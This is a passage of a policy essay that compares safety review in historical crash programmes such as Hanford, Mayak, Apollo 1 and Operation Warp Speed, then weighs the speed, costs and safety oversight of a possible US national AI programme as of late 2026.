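More fuel would supply enough extra neutrons to make up for those the xenon absorbed. DuPont had built spare tubes that could hold it, and the reactor reached full power in February 1945. With only 1,500 tubes, the company would have had to run the reactor at low power or rebuild it. DuPont's engineers added the spare tubes because they assumed the physicists had missed something, not because a safety review had called for them or because they had predicted the xenon problem. DuPont could insist on the change because it was responsible for building a reactor that worked.

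DuPont took much less care over the chimneys. When workers dissolved used fuel to extract the plutonium, radioactive iodine-131 escaped into the air. It settled on grass, passed into cows' milk and collected in people's thyroid glands. Half of any iodine-131 decays every eight days, so storing the fuel for an extra 40 days would have cut the release to 1/32 of what it was. But in 1945 the Manhattan Project wanted plutonium quickly. A federal study in the 1990s estimated that Hanford released about 685,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1947, most of it in 1945.

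Herbert Parker's health physicists measured the radiation and helped to choose weather that would disperse it, but they couldn't stop production. After the war, longer storage and filters greatly reduced the releases. In December 1949, however, operators at Hanford deliberately dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, releasing about 8,000 curies, partly to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the air. People living nearby learned about the releases only in 1986. A large study published in 2002 found no link between estimated doses and thyroid disease, although critics thought the estimates were too uncertain for the study to detect one.

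### Workers and villagers at Mayak

The Soviet plutonium works in the southern Urals, now called Mayak, started its first reactor in June 1948. Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009) note in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* that general safety standards came into force the same year. The limit for workers was roughly 0.3 sieverts a year, compared with the usual limit of 0.02 today. A sievert measures radiation by the harm it is likely to do.

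According to *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers*, the average gamma-ray dose in 1951 was 0.3 sieverts. This equalled the limit, so many workers must have exceeded it. Over their careers, 17 per cent of workers received more than 1 sievert.

*Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes these exposures to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. This explanation is more convincing for plutonium dust than for gamma rays. Workers wore film badges from the start, as *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers* reports, so managers had figures for external radiation. But monitoring of plutonium inside the body began only in the 1960s, and according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*, workers had no respirators between 1949 and 1958.

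In January 1949, leaking tubes forced managers to shut down Mayak's only reactor. The Soviet Union didn't have enough uranium for a second load of fuel, so workers removed the radioactive fuel, largely by hand, and put it back after the repairs. Plant doctors could recommend moving sick workers to cleaner jobs, but they belonged to the same secret organisation as the managers and couldn't stop work like this.

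Mayak also poured liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers relied on for drinking water. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* puts the volume at 76 million cubic metres, with about 95 per cent of the radioactivity entering the river between March 1950 and November 1951. About 23,500 people lived in 41 villages downstream. The authorities began restricting use of the water in 1951 and moved about 7,500 people away between 1953 and 1961. Standring and colleagues point out that the villagers had already received most of their dose by then. Average doses in the evacuated villages ranged from 0.035 to 1.7 sieverts.

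Nearly all of this waste went into the river after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the deadline for that bomb can't explain the dumping. By then Mayak was producing plutonium for a growing arsenal and still didn't have enough storage for its waste. In 1957 a waste tank exploded, and the authorities evacuated another 10,200 people.

Outsiders learned the details only around the end of the Cold War. American and Russian scientists then studied the workers and villagers for about 30 years and found higher rates of leukaemia and other cancers. Their results now help set radiation limits worldwide. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) reports that the US government stopped supporting the studies after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

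### The Apollo fire

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal. Their cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which nylon and Velcro burn fiercely. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the pressure from the fire held it shut. NASA hadn't classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel.

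Several people had warned of problems before the Apollo 1 fire in January 1967. In December 1965 General Samuel Phillips, the Apollo programme director, sent the company building the spacecraft a severe review of its management and workmanship. In August 1966 the crew complained about flammable material in the cabin. Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft programme, ordered its removal, but there was still plenty in the cabin at the time of the fire. In September 1966 an executive at General Electric, which advised NASA on reliability, wrote to Shea about the danger of fire. Shea thought there was enough margin to keep a fire from starting, but admitted that NASA would have a problem if one did.

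NASA had used pure oxygen on sixteen earlier crewed flights without a fire, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if each flight had a 10 per cent chance of a fire, there would still be about a 19 per cent chance (0.9¹⁶) of sixteen flights without one.

After the Apollo 1 fire, James Webb persuaded President Johnson to let NASA investigate itself. The director of a NASA research centre led the review board, and most of its members worked for NASA. The board's report, published in April 1967, was still very critical. The board couldn't identify the exact source of the fire but thought an electrical arc most likely. It blamed the sealed oxygen cabin, the amount of flammable material, vulnerable wiring and plumbing, and poor arrangements for escape. The board knew that Congress was holding its own hearings, so a lenient report would have been hard to defend. In 1968 Congress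 created a permanent safety panel for NASA, but it could only advise.

NASA fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced most of the flammable material and protected the wiring. It also mixed nitrogen with the cabin's oxygen on the launch pad. The first crewed Apollo flight took place in October 1968, about twenty months later than planned. The Moon landing was delayed much less, if at all, because NASA kept testing rockets without crews and the lunar module was late anyway.

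### Vaccine trials in Operation Warp Speed

Warp Speed's vaccine developers made doses before the results were in and prepared their large trials before finishing the small ones, while the FDA examined data as it arrived. Making doses early mostly risked money rather than volunteers' safety.

The large Covid-19 vaccine trials kept their usual protections. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive the vaccine or a placebo, and neither the volunteers nor their doctors knew which it was. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people and Pfizer about 44,000. An independent board monitored the results of each trial and could recommend stopping it. AstraZeneca's American trial paused for almost seven weeks after a volunteer fell ill, and Johnson & Johnson's paused for eleven days.

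In June 2020 the FDA said a vaccine would have to be at least 50 per cent effective. It then decided to require that at least half the volunteers be two months past their final dose. Serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. The rule made authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November practically impossible, and the White House held it up. On 6 October the FDA published it anyway, in papers for its outside advisers. The White House approved it the same day, although President Trump called it "another political hit job".

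The rule caused little delay. Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked on 9 November and applied for authorisation on 20 November, when it had the required safety data. The full delay may have been a little longer, because Pfizer had dropped a plan to analyse its results earlier after discussions with the FDA.

The FDA was less independent than this episode suggests. It belonged to the same government department as Warp Speed, and the president could dismiss its head. In March 2020 it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug President Trump was promoting for COVID-19, but had to withdraw the authorisation in June. Still, it had career scientists, published standards and a tradition of consulting outside advisers in public. The companies also had reason to support the FDA. In September, nine of their chief executives promised not to seek approval before large trials had shown their vaccines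 were safe and effective. Pew surveys found the share of Americans willing to be vaccinated fell from 72 per cent in May to 51 per cent in September, so a rushed approval could have left the companies with a vaccine that many people refused.

Even large trials miss rare side effects, so a programme that releases a product quickly also needs someone who can suspend its use afterwards. If none of n vaccinated volunteers has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or one in 5,000 for the 15,000 people vaccinated in Moderna's trial. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine turned out to cause a dangerous form of blood clotting in a few people per million. One case in its trial caused the October pause, but investigators couldn't tell from a single case whether the vaccine was responsible. American regulators suspended the vaccine for ten days in April 2021, after finding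 six cases among nearly 7 million people.

### When the promoter is also the regulator

After the war, Congress transferred the American atomic programme to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A 1954 law required the AEC both to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from it. These two duties created a conflict of interest, even if every official was honest.

Suppose an agency and the public would each lose 10 from a six-month safety delay. Going ahead has a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident, from which the public would lose 400 but the agency only 100. The expected loss from going ahead is 20 for the public and 5 for the agency, so the agency prefers to go ahead even though the public would be better off waiting. An agency that promotes the technology also tends to lose more from a delay than the public does, which makes the conflict worse.

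In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission's committee of reactor experts wrote in a letter that there wasn't enough information to be sure that Fermi 1, a new type of reactor near Detroit, would be safe. The Commission allowed construction to begin anyway and tried to keep the letter private. The following year Congress required the committee to publish its reports on reactor licences. Fermi 1 partly melted in October 1966, without injuring anyone.

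A second dispute, in the early 1970s, concerned the emergency water supply meant to cool a reactor if its normal cooling fails. Small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that the water might not reach the fuel. The AEC's regulators needed more research, but the division responsible for developing new reactors controlled the funding and was more interested in its next design. At public hearings, some of the AEC's own scientists contradicted its assurances.

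Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. From January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors, and another agency took over research and development. The split removed one conflict of interest but created a different bias. A regulator gets blamed for an accident but gets little credit for a reactor that works, so it may demand too much. In 2024 Congress told the commission to revise its mission so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The split also didn't make the regulator competent immediately. The accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious at an American nuclear power station, happened four years later.

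### Dangers to the mission and dangers to bystanders

Critics of crash programmes often say that they examine dangers to the mission more closely than dangers to bystanders.

| Danger | Who reviewed it | Independent? | Able to stop work? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Physicists designing the bomb | No | Yes, since Compton had agreed to stop if they couldn't rule it out | They ruled it out, and the project continued |
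| Trinity fallout | Project doctors and scientists | No | No | Planners missed families in the fallout; compensation from 2025 |
| Iodine from Hanford | The plant's health physicists | No | No | Large releases in 1945, then longer storage and filters |
| An underpowered Hanford reactor | DuPont's engineers | Of the physicists, yes | They could change the design | Spare tubes overcame the xenon |
| Radiation at Mayak | Plant doctors and monitors | No | No | Very high doses; late evacuation of villages |
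| Fire in the Apollo cabin | NASA managers, with warnings from the crew and a contractor | Mostly no | The managers could, but didn't | Three deaths and a redesigned spacecraft |
| Vaccine side effects | The FDA and trial boards | Largely | The FDA could; the boards could recommend it | Authorisation in December 2020; later pause for one vaccine |

The two bomb projects fit this claim well. Hanford's first reactor had a third more tubes than the physicists thought necessary, but its chemical plants at first had no filters to catch radioactive iodine. The Manhattan Project also shipped a 214-ton steel container to the Trinity site to save the plutonium if the bomb failed to explode properly. It didn't use the container, but it took far more trouble over it than over the nearby ranchers.

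NASA missed the danger of a fire in the Apollo cabin, even though it threatened the crew and the whole programme. Its engineers were thinking about flight and didn't recognise the danger of a rehearsal on the ground. In the vaccine trials, regulators looked closely at harm to healthy people, because the law required it and Warp Speed could succeed only if millions of people agreed to be vaccinated. The nuclear programmes didn't need the agreement of the ranchers in New Mexico or the villagers on the Techa, who didn't know about the danger. Any cancers would appear years later, when it would be hard to prove the cause.

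### Does review always cost time?

DuPont's spare tubes are the best evidence that caution can save time. The ignition calculation caused almost no delay, because a few physicists did it while others carried on working. Apollo was interrupted for a long time because an accident revealed the danger, and replacing flammable material in 1966 would have been much quicker.

Some precautions would have caused delays. Storing Hanford's fuel for another 40 days would have delayed the first plutonium by the same amount, but would not have changed the rate of later deliveries. The plutonium bomb would have been ready in September 1945 instead of August. Precautions at Mayak would have required building more waste tanks or producing less plutonium. Neither project accepted such a delay to protect people living nearby.

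People are also more likely to remember missed dangers than needless delays, because a missed danger leaves victims and an inquiry, while a review that delays something harmless leaves hardly any trace. In 2020, some researchers argued that deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers would give results sooner than waiting for them to catch the virus, but American companies kept to ordinary trials. By December, about 3,000 Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day, so even a short delay could mean many more deaths. However, the supply of doses would have limited the benefit of a faster decision. Only about 3 million Americans had received a first dose by the end of the year.

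## Would a national AI programme be faster, and what would it displace?

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that the United States could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled its companies' computers and spent the same share of GDP on AI as it once spent on NASA. That would be about 500 times the largest run at the time they wrote. They thought this would put the country about two years ahead of schedule, and that pooling alone would account for one of those years. Nobody has started such a project, and companies have since spent so much that the estimate needs redoing.

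### How the estimate works

Berg and Ho reached their figure in two ways. One starts from money:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80 per cent of this buys hardware.
2. A dollar of hardware performs 22 billion operations a second in the first year, and 30 per cent more in each later year.
3. The chips run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed.
4. Less precise arithmetic doubles the number of operations.

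Multiplying these together gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The other calculation starts from the number of chips. Analysts count AI chips of all makes in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same work. Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's US sales and expected the country to have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. On the assumptions above, running all of them for 100 days would provide about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, though Berg and Ho estimated nearer 3 × 10²⁹.

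The project would buy almost all of its chips from the supply that companies were going to buy anyway. Its advantage is that one organisation could use all those chips at once.

The two-year gain also depends on how fast training runs would have grown without a project. If their compute quadruples every year, as Berg and Ho assumed, the companies would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the second half of 2029. Epoch AI now estimates that it grows about fivefold a year, which would bring the date forward to around the end of 2028 and cut the gain to one year.

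Berg and Ho thought the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Gas-fired plants already due to open in 2027 could supply 8.8 gigawatts. The government could instead enlarge a site at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania and requisition about 2 per cent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 per cent of Pennsylvania's from nearby power stations.

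The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. Berg and Ho seem to have assumed that a chip working at 40 per cent of its rated speed uses 40 per cent of its rated power, but a busy chip draws most of its power whether or not it is calculating efficiently. Without that assumption, the project would need more than 18 gigawatts. As a rough check, OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At that rate, 27 million would need 29 gigawatts, or about 15 after two years of the efficiency gains Berg and Ho expected.

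A single site in Pennsylvania drawing 15 gigawatts would need more than a fifth of the state's generating capacity on top of what its owners already plan to build. Spreading the run over several sites would strain the grid much less but would create the vulnerable links that worried Gladstone AI's specialists.

### What companies have done since

Companies already invest in AI at about the rate Berg and Ho imagined for the state. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that AI data centres and their equipment accounted for about 0.8 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, the same share as NASA at its peak. The estimate excludes what American companies build abroad, and it is approximate because it attributes to AI all spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend.

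Company accounts give a much larger figure. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. This total is worldwide and includes things like Amazon's warehouses, but it is about the same as Berg and Ho's entire three-year budget of $732 billion. In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

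OpenAI may soon have as many chips as the imagined project. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. Two more years of growth at that rate would give it about 28 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. OpenAI's own forecast of its electricity capacity suggests over 20 million. It wouldn't use them all to train one model, though, since about half its computing went to serving customers in 2025.

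### What a state could still add

The companies are not short of money at present. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarises an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, which concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. This could change within a few years. The leading developers have been expanding their computing faster than the world's supply of chips has grown, partly by taking a larger share of that supply. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), once they have most of the supply, quadrupling their computing each year would require the industry's capital spending to more than double each year. If spending is $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to pass $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of US GDP.

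Private investors would pay for that only if AI had already begun to make the economy grow much faster. A government that thought national security depended on it could borrow the money anyway, as the United States did in the Second World War. Public money might therefore matter a lot around 2029, but it would make little difference now.

Pooling the companies' chips would help immediately. At the end of 2025 the five leading American developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI, the largest. Berg and Ho had expected a multiple of four to five. The time gained depends on how fast computing grows and on whether the project keeps serving the companies' customers. The table assumes that each developer, like OpenAI, uses half its chips for research and training.

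| What the project does | Time gained if computing grows 4 times a year | Time gained if it grows 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pools the chips and keeps serving customers | 11 months | 9 months |
| Pools the chips and stops serving customers | 17 months | 15 months |

So Berg and Ho's estimate that pooling would gain a year still looks about right. Gaining the extra six months in the bottom row would mean cutting off about a billion users and losing the revenue that pays for much of the computing.

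Companies also pool some chips without the government. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data centre in Memphis and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. A developer with a better use for chips can often rent them from a rival, so a forced merger may gain less.

The United States has about seven times China's computing capacity, which is a lead of about 21 months if capacity triples each year, yet American models are only six to nine months ahead. By the same proportion, the 11-month gain in computing from pooling would extend the lead in model quality by three to five months. This estimate is very rough because Chinese companies also gain from distillation and published research, though a larger American lead wouldn't prevent either.

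Legal priority would help with some shortages. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered capacity late. A DX rating would help a project get what it needs from American factories, but it wouldn't bind factories in South Korea or Taiwan. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips, is becoming a binding constraint. Two South Korean companies make most of this memory, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

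The government has more control over land, permits and the electricity grid. Power stations of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, and Berg and Ho expected government backing to shorten this considerably. Without such backing, developers now take the largest data centres from empty land to operation in under two years, so faster permits would save only months on each site. They would matter more if the next sites need several times as much power as any grid can spare.

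### What could slow a project down

Some research steps have to happen in order, however many chips a project has. Before a very large training run, developers run smaller ones first to find out what will go wrong. Berg and Ho suggest this may be partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected.

Suppose a project starts from the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its engineers increase compute by no more than ten times per run. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP then takes three runs. If each run lasts 100 days and the engineers spend three months studying the results before starting the next, the work takes 16 months. A project that began in December 2026 with every chip already in place would finish in spring 2028. Companies have become secretive about training, so there may already have been larger runs than Grok 4's that are not publicly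 known, in which case the project could skip one of the three runs.

Secrecy would also slow the project. In 2025 the government typically took about eight months to process a Top Secret clearance. If researchers had to wait that long before starting, the project would lose most of the 11 months it gained from pooling. Many might not get a clearance at all. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that in 2022, 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States.

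The Manhattan Project had a similar problem and made exceptions. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first reactor, and General Groves ordered Robert Oppenheimer's clearance over the objections of security officers. A director of an AI project could do the same, but each exception would weaken the project's protection against Chinese spies, which is one of the main reasons for having the project.

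Some staff would leave. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. They were protesting against a single contract and could easily find other work. If a national project absorbed all the leading developers, researchers would have fewer places to go, and some would stay out of patriotism or to use the world's largest computers. Pay is a more predictable problem, because Meta has offered top researchers enormous packages that the civil service can't match. The government could hire researchers through a contractor, as it did at Los Alamos.

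A national AI project would also lack a clear end point. Groves knew the Manhattan Project had succeeded when the bomb exploded, but people disagree about what would count as AGI. A director could choose a measurable target such as 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but this could measure the wrong thing, as the Fifth Generation project's target did. A set of difficult practical tasks would be a better target, but the director would still have to decide whether a model that passed 90% of them was nearly finished or had reached the limit of its method.

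### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump established by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI programme. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the mission's purpose is to use AI in science, and the order doesn't mention AGI.

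The order told the Department of Energy to build a platform joining its supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges for it and 270 days to demonstrate the platform on one of them. The demonstration depended on funding from Congress. The order set no deadline for discoveries.

In July 2026, about a month before the 270 days ran out, the department showed a recorded demonstration to an audience in Washington, some of whom had hoped for a live one. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, the platform lets researchers sign in once to use commercial AI models, simulation tools and the laboratories' data.

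The Genesis Mission had no defined budget when it began. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 agencies and names 18 challenges, including childhood cancer, the electricity grid, quantum computers, nuclear weapon parts and the analysis of old space data. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* reports that the money will come from agencies such as NASA and the National Science Foundation, while total federal research funding is due to fall. Much of it may therefore be money that would have gone to science anyway. Even if it were all new, it would only match what the four largest technology companies spend in a little over two days.

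The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists the first 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to make nuclear power stations quicker and cheaper to build and run. According to a report in *Science* quoted by the Association of American Universities (AAU), all but one of the first winners will get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months' work, and teams that do well can apply for $6 million to $15 million more.

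In October the department chose 12 projects for these larger awards, which total $159 million. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* mentions a computer model of a fusion device, a way of extracting rare-earth elements and an assistant for operating particle accelerators.

Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, says it needs more money and calls it a "decade-long endeavor", according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion in 2027 for the office that oversees the mission. Both chambers rejected the request, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for the work, spread across three other offices. Companies have promised $2.5 billion, mostly in computing and access to their models.

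Of the four features of a single-goal programme, the Genesis Mission has only central authority, and only in a weak form. The energy secretary runs it within one department, while the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies, which keep their own missions. It has dozens of objectives, no deadline for any of them, and no priority over other users for chips or power. It is a broad research programme with shared tools, closer to what Chessen and Martell want than to what the Commission recommended, though it has little of Chessen and Martell's emphasis on education or safety.

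It does resemble a priority programme in one respect, its effect on the rest of the Energy Department's research. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) shows that the White House proposes to move $1.2 billion from the Office of Science to the new AI and quantum office. The Office of Science would lose 13 per cent of its budget, with biological and environmental research losing 54 per cent and advanced computing 1 per cent. The American Institute of Physics reports that the department would close a facility for measuring atmospheric radiation, and that its remaining environmental modelling would concentrate on AI and the Genesis Mission.

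The administration had separate reasons for cutting climate research, so the Genesis Mission does not account for all of the proposed cuts. The House refused most of them and proposed a small increase for the Office of Science. Science funding was defended mainly by Congress this time, whereas James Webb had defended NASA's science budget from inside the agency.

### What a larger project would take from other users

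The five leading developers used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller companies' language models, video and advertisement recommendations, image generation, and work in biology and robotics. If a national project took every AI chip in the country, as Berg and Ho's calculation implies, these uses would all stop in the United States during the training run.

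A project that took only 27 million H100-equivalents would do less damage than people would have expected in 2025, because the supply has grown so fast. If the world's stock continues to triple each year, 27 million would be about a fifth of the total at the end of 2027. The project would also need all of them for only 100 days and could then return them. A company that sells advertising could probably survive the interruption, but a start-up whose whole product depends on rented chips might not.

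Other users are already losing out, even without a national project. After a 30 per cent rise in chip prices, a university group with a fixed grant can buy 23 per cent less computing. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* notes that AI spending can also raise borrowing costs and take up land that would otherwise be used for warehouses. *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) reports a Pantheon analyst's finding in February 2026 that American companies' investment in equipment would be falling each year without AI. AI may be crowding out other investment, or other companies may have had little reason to invest, in which case AI is displacing nothing. CRE Daily's *Data Centers Power Most Of US GDP Growth In 2025* reports the economist Jason Furman's intermediate view that, without the AI boom, lower interest rates and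 energy costs might have given other industries a modest boost.

A state project would change who goes without scarce goods such as chips or transformers. In a market, the price rises and the buyers who value them least, or have the least money, give up. Under a priority rating, a hospital or a water company may have to wait however much it is willing to pay, and the official who grants the rating has to judge which uses matter. Giving top priority only to individual urgent orders, as the Manhattan Project did, would limit the harm.

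Researchers are the hardest resource to increase quickly. Goolsbee's finding that federal research money partly goes into higher pay should apply strongly here, since companies already compete hard for a few hundred people. A merger would mostly take them away from commercial products and from rival versions of the same research. The country would avoid some duplicated work but lose independent attempts like the Navy's work on thermal diffusion, which helped the Manhattan Project in 1944.

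### Is the language-model route too narrow?

This concentration would be a poor bet if LLM progress were about to stall, as the CSET researchers feared in 2025. Results in mathematics since then count heavily against the stronger versions of that claim. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in mathematicians' papers, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025.

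The models also seem to do more than recombine what people already know. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that they credited the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model.

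The Chinese critics were right that plain text prediction wasn't enough. Developers got these abilities partly by adding reinforcement learning and letting models use tools such as proof checkers. It is fair to call the result a hybrid system, but companies built it by extending LLMs. Tang Jie, who expected larger models to keep improving, would have been more likely to predict this than Zhu Songchun, who called them a dead end.

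LLMs have also begun to speed up the research that produces them. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't check how METR reached this figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the assessment was made public.

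METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* used OpenAI data on how well the company's models predict unseen text. The error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although the usual relationship between computing power and error would suggest a slowdown. Better methods must account for much of the acceleration.

If so, Berg and Ho's FLOP target is a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it was in 2025. A project might gain more by making the companies share their research methods than by making them share chips. Delays would also set the project back further. If research moves twice as fast, an eight-month wait for clearances loses as much progress as a sixteen-month wait did before.

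The evidence on open-ended work is less favourable to LLMs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Epoch AI is one small organisation judging its own kind of work, but a system would need to overcome these weaknesses to run a research programme without help.

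AI systems have also improved quickly at other open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI system completes a real freelance project at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. That system still falls short on more than half of the projects, but a method at its limit probably wouldn't improve that fast.

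The difference between mathematics and open-ended research has two plausible explanations, which lead to different policies. The first is that a computer can check a proof, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. This is harder with a research plan whose value becomes clear only years later. If that is the only problem, better ways of grading such work might solve it without a new kind of AI. The second is that LLMs lack something more basic, such as the ability to learn steadily from experience as an employee does, in which case a much larger training run could disappoint. The 2026 results make the first explanation more likely than it looked a year earlier, but they don't rule out the second.

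### How a state could narrow or widen the field

Private investors already put most of their AI money into LLMs, so a national project would not create this concentration, but it could worsen it by taking chips from biology, robotics and vision researchers who use other kinds of model. A merger would also leave one director to decide when the main method had stopped working, whereas five companies could now each change course separately.

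The Genesis Mission has so far expanded the uses of AI more than its methods. The order establishing it calls for specialised models trained on scientific data, and its robotic laboratories would let AI learn from physical experiments, which is close to what advocates of embodied AI want. But many of its teams will start with the same commercial LLMs used elsewhere, and a $750,000 award won't pay for developing a serious alternative.

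A large project could give other approaches much more computing power. If it set aside 2 per cent of 27 million H100-equivalents for them, their developers would have 540,000, more than OpenAI's entire supply at the end of 2024. The main training run would take 102 days instead of 100. That 2 per cent would be hard to protect once the main run fell behind schedule. Soviet bomb designers slowed work on their own better design under similar time pressure.

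## Would safety review survive in a national AI programme?

Most safety review of frontier AI takes place inside the companies that build it. As of December 2026, no American official has to approve a model before a developer trains it or starts using it internally. A national programme would therefore inherit only part of a review system, and would have to build the rest while racing to develop the technology.

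### Review in December 2026

The leading developers publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the precautions they will take if a model acquires them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) compared several of these frameworks in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. OpenAI promised new tests each time a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubled, Anthropic each time it quadrupled and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. Anthropic's framework also let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was getting ahead.

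Some states have made parts of safety review compulsory. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company the law covers. Illinois has the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these states has an official who approves models before release, and the White House has proposed overriding state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

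An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets federal agencies examine a new model for up to a month before its release, but only if the developer agrees, Newsday reports. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The administration has kept the details confidential, and in September a coalition of advocates asked President Trump to publish them, in a letter from ARI (2026). Without those details, outsiders can't tell what the agencies test for or what result would worry them.

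The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It has four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

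The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an auditor it likes. The companies have until 31 December to form their internal teams and hire auditors, and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their controls. The auditors will therefore start work before the standards are due. The White House used softer wording for the board committees, which "will aim" to meet by the end of January, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

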